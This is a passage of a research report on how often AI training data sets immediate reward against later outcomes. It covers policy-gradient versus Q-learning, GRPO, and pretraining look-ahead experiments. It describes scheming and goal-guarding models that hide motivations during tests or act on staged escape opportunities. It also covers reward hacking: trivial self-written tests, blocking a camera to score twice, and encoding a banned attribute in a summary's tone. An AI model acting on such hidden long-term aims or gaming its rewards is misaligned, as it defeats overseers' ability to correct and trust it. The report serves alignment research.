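# How often AI training sets present reward against later outcomes

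## What counts as a conflict between present reward and later outcomes

Companies train large language models in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. During later stages, it writes answers or takes actions, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning, and they call the score a reward. The reward tends to come quickly, as when a rater picks the better of two replies or a program runs tests on a piece of code. If the reply or the code later helps or harms people, that usually happens too late to change the score.

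Models may still act for the sake of those later effects. AI safety researchers worry about this because a model with aims that outlast its training could behave well in training just to protect those aims. Training directly discourages such aims only when acting on them lowers reward, so it matters how often real training data contains such situations. Nobody seems to have published a direct count. Counting them is difficult partly because the result depends on which situations are included.

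### Reward, updates and episodes

The basic loop is short. As Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe it, developers take a prompt, sample responses from the model, give each response a number, and then change the model's parameters (the values inside the network that determine its output) to favor the responses with higher numbers. The textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a simple rule for the change, which in modern notation reads:

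Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a)

θ stands for the parameters, α for a small step size, r for the reward, and b for a baseline, often the average reward of the responses to the same prompt. The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the sampled action, a, more probable. Suppose the model writes four answers to a math problem, and the one correct answer gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the update pushes the probability of the correct answer up with a weight of 0.75 and that of each wrong answer down with a weight of 0.25.

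The outside world affects this update only through the reward, r. If code passes its tests and then crashes someone's server a month later, r does not change.

An "episode" is the stretch of activity that a reward covers, but the word is used in different ways. In the standard setup for training on human preferences, Lambert explains, an episode is one prompt and one completion, and the completion does not affect which prompt comes next. Other kinds of training run over many turns. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two kinds of episode. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training actively pressures a model to care about consequences. A moment falls within that period if events at that moment could still affect the updates for the model's action. If a training run lasts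 from January 1 to July 1, no update can respond to consequences more than six months away, so the incentivized episode can last at most six months and may be far shorter. The "intuitive episode" is whatever natural-seeming unit the developers decide to call an episode and give reward at the end of, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user.

This report calls the first of these an "episode" and the second a "nominal episode". The two often coincide, because developers tend to reset the environment when they give the reward, but current research includes clear cases where they differ. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on games such as Minesweeper and Wordle. The model got three attempts at each game, which the paper calls episodes, and could see the full record of its earlier attempts. The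 reward was the number of wins over all three attempts, and the training update used that total. Suppose cautious play wins each attempt half the time, for an expected 1.5 wins, while using the first attempt only to explore loses that attempt but wins the other two, for a total of 2. A model that explores gives up reward on the first attempt for the sake of the later ones, but it gives up none over all three attempts, which is the stretch that training responds to.

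*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) uses a similar scheme with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later attempts count toward the credit for earlier ones. A higher factor encourages more exploration early on. Developers therefore partly choose how long an episode is in Carlsmith's first sense, and the name they give to a unit of training is poor evidence of that length.

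Suppose a company wants a model to serve its long-run profits, and supervisors give reward today for decisions they predict will raise profits in five years. Carlsmith still places those profits outside the episode, because the update responds to the prediction and the actual profits can't influence it. This seems right, but it means that graders with good foresight can remove conflicts without lengthening the episode, by giving the most reward to the action that turns out best.

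### Gold coins and the sorting of motivations

Carlsmith illustrates the main worry with a game in which developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model could learn to pursue coins within the ten minutes, or it could learn to pursue coins over all time. Either way it spends the ten minutes collecting coins and may score the same.

The second goal is a beyond-episode goal, meaning one that gives weight to outcomes after the episode ends. Carlsmith observes that goals do not come with time limits by default, so a model given five minutes to solve a math problem may still care whether it gets solved after the five minutes are up. He also suggests two reasons why the goal of getting coins over all time might last through training. The model might lack situational awareness, meaning knowledge that it is a model in training and of how that training works,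 and so not know that other episodes exist. Or training might have offered it few chances to trade coins now for coins later. This last suggestion is a claim about training data, and what follows bears on whether it is true.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, helps explain why a handful of missing trades makes such a difference. It defines a motivation as a pattern inside the model that favors actions expected to bring about some result. (The term is meant for predicting behavior and doesn't assume that anything inside the network resembles a desire.) Reinforcement learning works on behavior, so a motivation gains or loses influence through the actions it causes. Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a second model. A motivation to obtain reward and a motivation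 to gain power in the distant future may both lead the agent to write the same high-scoring code. If so, both get the same reinforcement, and which one the model ends up with depends on other things, such as which is simpler for the network to represent or quicker to act on. Tendencies a model never exercises might also wither on their own, according to the essay. When present reward conflicts with later outcomes, the two motivations lead to different actions, and training reinforces the motivation whose action gets the higher reward.

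Even then, the model has to take the action that gives up present reward at least occasionally. Clay and colleagues trained several models to produce one exact line from a film, with reward only for a perfect match. A model that began with about a 3.5 percent chance of producing the line learned it after 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that began at about 0.5 percent never learned it. The task did not involve long-term goals, but the result applies more generally because behavior that never appears in the samples earns neither reward nor penalty.

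How often training data contains conflicts is a separate question from how strict the training is. Carlsmith uses the term "slack" for the room that training leaves for behavior scoring below the maximum. If the only gold objects in training are coins, a model that pursues gold in general scores the same as a model that pursues coins, however little slack there is. If a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a coin, the first model will go for the cupcake while the second still goes for the coin. Even strict training therefore leaves beyond-episode goals alone when the data contains no conflicts, and lax training may do the same when conflicts are common but each one lowers the model's score only slightly.

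### A formal definition

Take a single decision within an episode and the actions open to the model at that point. Let R(a) be the expected within-episode reward of action a, counting what the model is likely to do for the rest of the episode. Let V(a) be the value of everything that happens after the episode as a result of a, judged by some stated goal. The decision contains a conflict if no action that maximizes R also maximizes V. Write a* for the best action by reward and a′ for the best action by later outcomes. The size of the sacrifice is then:

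R(a*) − R(a′)

If several actions tie for the best later outcome, a′ is the one among them that costs the least reward.

In an example from Carlsmith, an agent can each day either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Suppose that training updates each day's behavior on that day's reward alone, and that the stated goal is the reward of the next day's agent. Taking has an R of 1 and a V of 0, and giving has an R of 0 and a V of 10, so the choice is a conflict with a sacrifice of 1. If training instead added up the reward over both days, there would be no conflict, because giving would also be the best action by reward. Researchers have tested real learning algorithms on games of this kind. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) used one to show that an environment can contain an incentive that stays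 hidden from the learner.

The definition excludes three cases. The first is when actions have no channel to later outcomes, meaning no causal path out of the episode, such as a file that persists, a user's decision, or another running copy of the model. V is then the same for every action, so the action that maximizes R also maximizes V. The second is a tie. If two answers earn equal reward and one leads to better later outcomes, a model can pick that one without giving up reward, and the choice has no effect on the update. The third is a goal that has no V. A model might care that its reply is honest and be indifferent to anything the reply leads to. Carlsmith counts this as a within-episode goal, although the model need not have any concept of an episode.

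The definition compares two extremes, but a real model might care about both reward and the future. Suppose it picks the action with the highest R + wV, where w is the weight it gives to later outcomes. In the game with the daily reward, it gives up its own unit only if 10w > 1, or w > 0.1. A model with a w of 0.05 takes the reward every time, so training never acts against its mild concern for tomorrow's agent. A conflict therefore exposes only those goals that are strong enough to outweigh the reward at stake. Where the model has many options between the extremes, a weak concern may show up as a small loss of reward, which slack could easily hide. For both reasons, a count of conflicts is more informative when it is reported with the sizes of the sacrifices.

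### Conflicts for one goal and not for another

V depends on a stated goal, so the number of conflicts in a dataset does too. Most cases involve one of four later outcomes: the welfare of the user, the lasting quality of the work, reward for other copies of the model or in other episodes, and the model's own future influence.

In an invented coding task, a model must fix a bug within a limited number of steps, and its reward is the share of hidden tests that pass. A quick patch has an expected reward of 0.95. Reworking the faulty module would leave the code in much better shape, but the model might run out of steps, so the expected reward is 0.85. The user needs a fix today. When the episode ends, the developers save the code for the user and start the next episode from an unrelated project.

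| Later outcome | Better action for it | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's welfare | Patch, given the user's deadline | No |
| The lasting quality of the work | Rework | Yes, with a sacrifice of 0.10 |
| Reward for other copies or episodes | Neither, since nothing carries over | No |
| The model's own future influence | Patch, since more reward means stronger reinforcement | No |

Small changes to the setup can change which rows count as conflicts. If the next episode began from the same codebase, the rework could make later tasks easier, and the third row would become a conflict. If the user planned to maintain the program for ten years, the first row might become one too. For a model that cares about resources it could command in the distant future, the task contains no conflict, because nothing in it affects those resources. This is troubling because safety researchers worry most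 about far-reaching goals, and reward from an isolated coding task can do very little to counter them.

The last row covers several different motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might pursue high reward on the current episode, strong reinforcement of each individual action, or its own deployment regardless of reward. In ordinary tasks these lead to much the same behavior, because earning reward is how a motivation gains influence. They lead to different behavior when developers run what *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes as an honest test, a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that seeks influence faces a conflict between the reward and its later influence, so it turns down the offer to avoid revealing its motivation. A model that seeks reward faces no such conflict and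 accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove the tendency before deployment.

A statement such as "5 percent of training tasks contain a conflict" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a goal. The same dataset can contain many conflicts over code quality and almost none over long-run power.

### Explicit trades, diverted effort and mistaken trades

A model with a beyond-episode goal can lose reward in several ways, only some of which resemble a choice between coins now and coins later.

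The plainest kind of conflict is the explicit trade, where the environment contains one option that is better for reward and another that is better for the later outcome, with a working channel to connect them. The honest test is an explicit trade for a model that seeks influence. Developers can also build such trades deliberately. Carlsmith proposes taking a model that has learned to pursue coins over all time, letting it swap present coins for future ones, and training against the swap. Explicit trades are the easiest conflicts to recognize in a dataset because one can, in principle, point to both options.

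A model can also lose reward by diverting effort to a long-term goal, which is harder to see than an explicit trade. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes for a math problem and spends them writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem at some point in the next century. The model loses reward because it spent those minutes on the letter instead of the mathematics. This can happen on almost any task, but it creates pressure against long-term goals only when the budget is tight enough that the diversion reduces reward. If a model has T tokens to spend and diverts x of them, it loses R(T) − R(T − x), where R is the reward as a function of the tokens left for the task. On a problem that needs half the available tokens, the model can divert the other half without losing reward. The loss begins sooner if the problem needs all the tokens or the setup penalizes length.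 Clay and colleagues added a length penalty to their film-line task to keep models from rambling their way to a match, and under a rule like that each wasted token reduces reward.

Diverted effort also fits the formal definition poorly. If the letter reaches readers, V differs between writing it and doing the mathematics, so the task contains a conflict in the strict sense. If the developers delete the letter along with everything else, V is the same either way and there is no conflict, yet the model loses the same reward by writing it. Counting diverted effort therefore requires looking at how models spend their time, whereas counting explicit trades can start from the design of the task.

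The same gap between the world and the model's picture of it can lead a model to give up reward for a later outcome it cannot affect. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that a model with long-term aims may fail to tell whether it is in training, in an evaluation or in real use. It might mistake a staged opportunity to escape oversight for a real one, act on it, and lose reward without gaining anything later. The definition above does not count this as a conflict, because no channel led out of the episode, but the model's behavior depends on its own estimate of V, which implied one. Training can thus weaken a beyond-episode goal even in a sealed environment, if the model wrongly believes its actions can have effects outside it. This pressure should shrink as models get better at judging their circumstances.

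The opposite error also occurs. A task may contain a real tradeoff that the model does not detect, as when a coin-collecting model has no information that there will be another episode. Anyone who examined the task would count a conflict, but a model that pursues coins over all time still collects as many in its ten-minute episode as any other model and gets full reward.

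## When training penalizes a model for giving up reward now

Training penalizes a model for giving up reward only if three conditions hold, so a conflict between present reward and later outcomes in the training data does not by itself push the model away from long-term goals. First, the action must be able to affect something after the episode, or the model must believe it can, because otherwise a model with a beyond-episode goal has no reason to give up reward. Second, the action must reduce present reward. Third, the update rule must count that lost reward against the action without counting the later benefit in its favor.

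The condition on the update rule is easy to overlook because the task alone doesn't determine whether it is met. In some small experiments, two algorithms given the same choices and rewards learned opposite behavior.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated. Krueger and colleagues built a version in which the other player is the agent itself, one time step earlier. The agent's reward depends on its current move and its previous one:

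| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the previous step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The agent gets no information before it moves, not even its own last move. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the algorithm was supposed to count only the current step's reward. An algorithm that does this should learn to defect, and they counted defection as passing the test.

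REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method with the same kind of update as the rule in the previous section, passed almost every time. The previous move adds 1 to the current reward if it was cooperation, so if the agent cooperates with probability p, the previous move adds p on average, whatever the agent does now. The expected reward is p − 1 for cooperating and p − 0.5 for defecting. Defecting earns 0.5 more at every value of p, so the average update lowers p until the agent nearly always defects. The agent's long-run reward per step is (p − 1)/2, which falls as training lowers p.

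Carlsmith calls his understanding of this argument hazy and raises a possible flaw in it. In his version of the game, an agent either takes 1 unit or gives 10 to the next day's agent. An agent that receives a gift does far better than expected that day, so training might reinforce whatever policy led to good days, including giving.

On average, gifts don't appear to reinforce giving. Suppose that half of all days begin with a gift and that the agent takes half the time, for an average reward of 5.5. After a gift, taking earns 11 and giving earns 10, which is 5.5 and 4.5 above the average. Without a gift, taking earns 1 and giving earns 0, which is 4.5 and 5.5 below it. Over both kinds of day, taking earns 0.5 more than the average and giving earns 0.5 less. Gifts do make individual updates noisier, and a lucky streak could reinforce giving for a while.

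### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperates

Q-learning instead keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, called a Q-value, and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues used averages of past rewards as the estimates, ignored all later reward as before, and had the agent choose an action at random a tenth of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated.

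If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so the agent would defect. But if an agent usually repeats its last move, most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, and most of its defection follows defection and earns −0.5. Cooperating can therefore look at least as good as defecting.

When cooperation has the higher Q-value, the agent cooperates and earns 0, but occasionally a random choice makes it defect right after cooperating, which earns 0.5. These rewards raise the estimate for defecting until it exceeds the estimate for cooperating. The agent then switches to defecting and earns 0.5 once, then −0.5 on each following step, so the estimate for defecting falls again and the agent goes back to cooperating. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07. In the other runs,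 the agent settled on defection, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

The policy gradient avoids this loop because each update uses a new sample from the current policy that doesn't depend on the previous move. Q-learning pools rewards from cooperative and uncooperative periods, so its estimate of the value of cooperating now includes some of the benefit of earlier cooperation.

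The cooperative result depends on how each run starts. The researchers gave the agent an invented memory of defecting and earning −0.5, and started every run as though the agent had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. But once the agent learned to cooperate, it kept cooperating through runs of 50,000 steps.

Theory gives some reason to expect the hovering. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about environments whose rewards depend on the agent's own policy. In these environments, algorithms that learn action values can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, which roughly means one whose actions still look best given that the agent follows it. Steady cooperation is not ratifiable here, because an agent that always cooperates could earn 0.5 more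 on the current step by defecting. The result applies only loosely, because the reward in this game depends on the last move and only indirectly on the policy.

### Selection among whole models

Developers can also add an outer loop that compares entire models and keeps the better ones. *Non-myopia stories* describes 100 models that collect stamps. Gradient descent updates each model every 10 days, and every 50 days the outer loop copies the 50 best models over the 50 worst. Gradient descent reinforces only what helps within 10 days, while the copying favors models that do well over 50 days, including any that give up stamps early to collect more later.

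Krueger and colleagues tested a method of this type, population-based training, on the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent learned by REINFORCE with the discount factor still at zero. At regular intervals, the outer loop replaced the worst fifth of a population of 10 to 1,000 agents with copies of the best fifth, judged by reward on the interval's final step. Large populations with short intervals often ended up cooperating, although single agents had defected under the same rewards and inner algorithm.

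A longer time horizon explains part of this, but cooperation appeared even when the outer loop acted after every step. The researchers suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and so has a higher score. In their example, five agents cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over a cooperator. On the next step, the new defector earns 0.5 because its own last move was cooperation, while the original defector earns −0.5. The best and worst agents are now both defectors, so the outer loop copies the new one over the original and defection spreads no further. The paper describes this cycle as repeating. By the payoffs in the table, however, both defectors earn −0.5 one step later and the cooperators begin to replace them, so defection does even worse than the paper describes.

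To check the explanation, the team replaced the copying with an outer loop that used REINFORCE on the summed reward of each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when intervals were longer than one step. The team also moved agents between copies of the game, so that the next agent received the benefit of cooperating. In most settings, this brought cooperation close to its level without an outer loop, but cooperation still reached 20 percent with ten agents and one-step intervals. The same remedy did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had produced faster shifts in users' interests.

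It is unclear how much this matters for large models. Carlsmith suspects that outer loops often exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. He counts it as an outer loop when researchers try several learning algorithms and keep the one that works best, so some selection among whole models is hard to avoid.

### Versions for language models

The prisoner's dilemma test examines a learning algorithm, so it is awkward to apply to a language model that has already been trained. The easiest adaptation is to explain the game in a prompt and watch how the model plays. But a model that cooperates might only be imitating how people write about prisoner's dilemmas, and a different wording might change the result. A more direct test would be to fine-tune the model on the game, rewarding it only for the current step, and see whether it keeps cooperating. Continued cooperation would be more worrying,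 although a capable model might recognize the test from the published paper. Nobody seems to have published results from this version.

The closest result is from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models play greedily in social dilemmas. The dilemmas involved other players, so the result is only weak evidence of how training affects a model's choice between reward now and reward later.

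*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about the update rule because it changed how far ahead training assigns credit while keeping the environments and rewards the same. In one task, a language model writes tests for a coding problem and then writes the code. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code then earns reward for passing those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives the test-writing step credit for the code's reward, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that made the second step easy. When training credited each step only with its own reward, the model still tried this trick but did not learn it, and its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

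Short-sighted (one-step) training removed an incentive to write trivial tests here, which is weaker than penalizing them. A trivial test can score as well as a thorough one on the first step. If a model already preferred trivial tests for some other reason, this training would do little to discourage them.

Their grid world comes closer to penalizing an agent for giving up reward now. The agent has to push a box into a hole in view of a camera, and the episode ends when the camera records a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera with one of its two boxes can score twice. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and the researchers added a reward for how much each move helps the intended plan, so a detour to the camera should lower the reward immediately. Agents trained over longer horizons still learned to block the camera, while those trained on single steps pushed in one box as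 intended.

### Eight attempts at one task

Language-model training now commonly uses group-relative updates, as in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). These updates follow the rule in the previous section, and the baseline is the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average. GRPO then divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

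Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task and seven score 1. In the eighth, it spends its time leaving notes for later copies of itself and scores 0. The average is 0.875, so before scaling, the eighth attempt has an advantage of −0.875 and each of the others has 0.125. The calculation leaves out any help the notes give a later copy, even though that help may be large.

Inheriting useful notes doesn't change this model's penalty for giving. All eight attempts start from the same place, so anything inherited raises the average as much as it raises each score. If seven attempts take and one gives in Carlsmith's game, each attempt that takes earns 1 and the one that gives earns 0 when there was no earlier gift. After a gift, they earn 11 and 10. The attempt that gives has an advantage of −0.875 in both cases.

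Scaling by the standard deviation increases the penalty for a rare trade. The formula in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives a standard deviation of √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.33, in the coding example, so the eighth attempt's advantage becomes about −2.65. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives an advantage of −2.47. *Beyond Variance* (2026) describes a lone failure among successes as a strong "do-not" signal.

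Scaling also makes the penalty depend on the size of the sacrifice relative to the other variation in the group, rather than on its absolute size. If the notes had lowered the eighth attempt's score by only 0.05, to 0.95, its scaled advantage would still be about −2.65, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. That holds only when the other seven scores are identical. If they vary a lot for unrelated reasons, a loss of 0.05 has little effect on the advantage.

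Other failures can also make the penalty for leaving notes harder to distinguish. If four of the eight attempts score 0, three because of ordinary bugs and one because of the notes, all four have an advantage of −0.5. If a task is so hard that every attempt fails, training doesn't penalize leaving notes.

If all eight attempts make the same choice and get the same score, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update, whether all of the attempts give up reward or none do. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls tasks with identical scores "zero-variance prompts". The rewards therefore don't correct a model that leaves notes and scores 0 on every attempt.

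*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group contains both successes and failures:

m = 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and N is the number of attempts. If a model leaves notes on 1 percent of attempts and succeeds on all the others, only about 8 percent of its groups of eight attempts will produce any update against the notes. If it leaves notes on 0.1 percent of attempts, the figure is 0.8 percent. If it leaves notes on 99 percent of attempts, the figure is again about 8 percent, because attempts without notes are then rare.

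We learn little from counting the conflicts in a dataset about how much pressure they put on a model's goals, unless we also know how often the model gives up immediate reward. That rate changes as the model learns. A goal-guarding model, which behaves well in training to keep its goals, might never do this, so training on a dataset full of conflicts could leave its goals unchanged.

### Rewards from past the boundary

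A count of conflicts also depends on where the episode really ends. Like *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, *MAGE* (2026) credits early attempts with reward from later ones, but it rewards each attempt, which it calls an episode, for its improvement over the one before. With two attempts and no discounting within an attempt, the credit that reaches the first one is:

R₁ + γ(R₂ − R₁) = (1 − γ)R₁ + γR₂

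R₁ and R₂ are the scores on the two attempts, and γ is the discount between them. If γ were 0.9, losing a point on the first attempt would lower the combined score by 0.1, and gaining one on the second would raise it by 0.9. Training would therefore reward giving up a point on the first attempt to gain one on the second, though someone who took the word "episode" literally would count that as a conflict.

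Later consequences can also affect training through the score, even when each step is credited separately. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicts the correct decision. In one variant, they credited the rewriting step only with its own score, but they based that score on how well a frozen model decided when it used the rewritten text. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality. Determining how far ahead training optimizes therefore requires tracing everything that affected the score before the update.

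## Pretraining text: experiments on looking ahead

During pretraining, a model goes through passages that someone has already written. At each position it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and training lowers a score called the loss. The loss at one position is:

−log p(the token that actually came next)

A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 0.05 has a loss of about 3. Low loss corresponds to high reward in reinforcement learning, and each passage corresponds to an episode.

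The model's guesses don't change the passage. If the passage says "the cat sat on the mat" and the model predicts "sofa", the next word it reads is still "mat". Researchers call this setup teacher forcing. Nobody reads the guess or acts on it either, so lower loss on a passage never conflicts with outcomes after the passage ends. This is an inference from the design of pretraining, and it holds whatever the passage is about.

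A prediction does affect the model's own parameters through the update, so a model could in principle use its predictions to influence what it later becomes. But the update pushes the model toward the author's words whatever it predicted. To steer its own training, the model would have to predict badly on purpose and understand that training very well.

A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so using some of it for anything other than prediction can also raise the loss. This creates pressure against everything useless for prediction, not against long-term goals in particular. A goal that stays inactive while the model predicts text uses almost none of that computation.

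Some pretraining text comes from earlier models. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained small models on children's stories written by GPT-4, and web pages can also contain model output. An earlier model's writing can therefore affect a later model's pretraining. But that influence begins when the earlier model writes the text, which is as fixed for the later model as any other text.

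### A trade inside one passage

The closest thing researchers have measured is a tradeoff between predicting the next token and predicting later tokens in the same passage. Language models are usually transformers, which compute a set of internal numbers, called hidden states, at each position. Computation at later positions can use the hidden states from earlier ones, so a model could use some of its computation at one position to prepare for later tokens and predict the next token less accurately as a result.

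*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) is an early study that contrasts two explanations for why hidden states often contain information about later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model computes some things because they will help later, even though they are irrelevant to the current prediction. Under "breadcrumbs", it computes only what helps now, which happens to help later too.

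To separate them, Wu and colleagues changed what the model learns from. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each position to reduce the loss there and at all later positions. Their "myopic" training blocks the second signal. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but their losses no longer shape those states. Two quantities then measure the effect of looking ahead:

- The myopia gap is the lowest loss that a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss that any model can reach.
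- The local myopia bonus is how much an ordinary model's loss would fall if the computation at the current position served only the current prediction, with the hidden states from earlier positions left as they were.

The bonus reflects the size of a sacrifice better than the gap does, because it measures how much accuracy the model gives up now. The gap measures the net effect of looking ahead, so it could be small even if the model gave up a lot of accuracy now and gained slightly more later.

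The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Current prediction only, with earlier hidden states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Bigram baseline, which sees only the current token | 5.33 |

The estimated gap is 0.12, so the myopic model typically gives the right token a probability about 11 percent lower. The estimated bonus is 0.02, or about 2 percent. Seeing earlier tokens at all lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps about 94 percent of that improvement. For a model of this size, most of what helps with later words in ordinary prose also helps with the next one, so there is little trade-off between the two.

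The same architecture does learn to prepare when a task requires it. In a synthetic task, a small two-layer model reads a stream of random numbers. With probability p, the right answer at each step is the sum of a sine function over the ten previous numbers. Otherwise, it is the current number. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small model, but it can compute one at each step and store it, even though this doesn't help with the current answer. With p at 0.3, the ordinary model's loss, scaled by p, was 0.003. The myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

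Even when p was 0.01, the ordinary model learned to store the sines. At that value of p, the chance that none of the next ten answers uses a given stored value is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Training can evidently teach a model to store information that is rarely useful later, as long as the loss includes the cases where it is useful.

Multiplication gave a similar result. On problems with a four-digit and an eight-digit number, an ordinary model the size of GPT-2 got 99 percent right, while a myopic one got 26 percent. In another test, the researchers padded pairs of five-digit numbers with extra zeros. The ordinary model did better with the padding, presumably because it used the extra positions for calculation. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39 to 5 percent with the padding.

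### Larger gaps in larger models, and in some tiny ones

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap widened with model size from 70 million parameters up. They concluded that larger models prepare for later tokens in a way that small ones cannot.

The Pythia experiment is harder to interpret than the one on GPT-2. Training the larger models from scratch would have taken too much data, so the researchers started from finished models that had been trained the ordinary way and continued with either ordinary or myopic training on 10 million short passages. A myopic run therefore began with a model that may already have relied on pre-caching, and part of the gap could reflect how hard pre-caching is to unlearn.

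Model size isn't the only thing that affects the gap between myopic and ordinary training. Rofin and colleagues' tiny story models had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. That gap of 0.76 is about six times the one in GPT-2, although both experiments used 64-token passages. The experiments used different text and models, and they also differed in which training signals they blocked. In a transformer, a set of weights turns each earlier hidden state into the form that later positions read. Wu and colleagues let the current loss train those weights, while Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal too. This gave Rofin and colleagues' myopic models less opportunity to learn how to use the past at all, which may account for some of the larger gap.

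Rofin and colleagues found a third way for a model to end up with information it doesn't need yet, which they call "circuit sharing". A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation it learns because it helps at one position also runs at others. This can produce something that looks like preparation even when no training signal favors preparing.

They then looked for the internal features of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that best predicted tokens up to five places ahead. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to predicting these tokens than features that mainly affected the next prediction. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation for much of the apparent foresight in language models, even where blocking pre-caching raises the loss.

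All these trades fall inside one episode, because the loss adds up over the whole passage. A model that predicts one token slightly worse in order to predict the next ten better makes the same kind of trade as the Minesweeper player that uses its first attempt to explore. The experiments show how training affects such trades when the later benefit is included in the loss. They give no direct evidence about goals that extend past the episode, since benefits that come after it don't affect the loss.

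### How far ahead models look

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied how far ahead such preparation reaches. They compressed a model's hidden states into short codes and measured how much the prompt's codes revealed about the model's state at later tokens. In sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting value after ten tokens. In a path-finding task on a graph, it stayed high for later steps. On short paths, the prompt's codes revealed more about the second intermediate point than the first, as though the model were working backward from the goal.

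The same study compared ordinary training with multi-token prediction, where the loss also covers several tokens beyond the next one. Multi-token prediction had little effect on how far ahead the models looked in the grammar task, but it raised accuracy on the longer paths from 60 to 85 percent. According to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), large models such as DeepSeek-V3 now use this kind of loss. It rewards looking further ahead within a passage, but the passage is fixed, so nothing that happens afterward can affect the loss.

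However, shared information is weak evidence of planning. A model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable later outputs but doesn't need a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives this example and sets a stricter test. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it.

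A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant" next. In the Qwen-3 family, the smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was right. Switching off the internal features for the planned word made models less likely to choose "an" correctly, so those features contributed to the choice.

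Planning over a whole line was much rarer. The largest model completed couplets with a rhyme about 60 percent of the time. The researchers could often make the larger models switch to a different rhyme by changing features at the end of the first line, but the rest of the new line fitted the new rhyme no better than the old line had. The models represented a rhyme in advance but did not build the line toward it. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did build lines toward a rhyme, so the result may not extend to other models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found differences between model families. Information about upcoming text increased with scale in all three families it tested, but only some models appeared to use it.

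Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be one reason for the limited planning. If a model fails to predict "an", the passage supplies it anyway, so the model can still predict "accountant" next. A model that trains on its own output has to continue from whatever it wrote. For this reason, they expect reinforcement learning to create more pressure to plan, though they did not test this.

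### Conflicts that the text only describes

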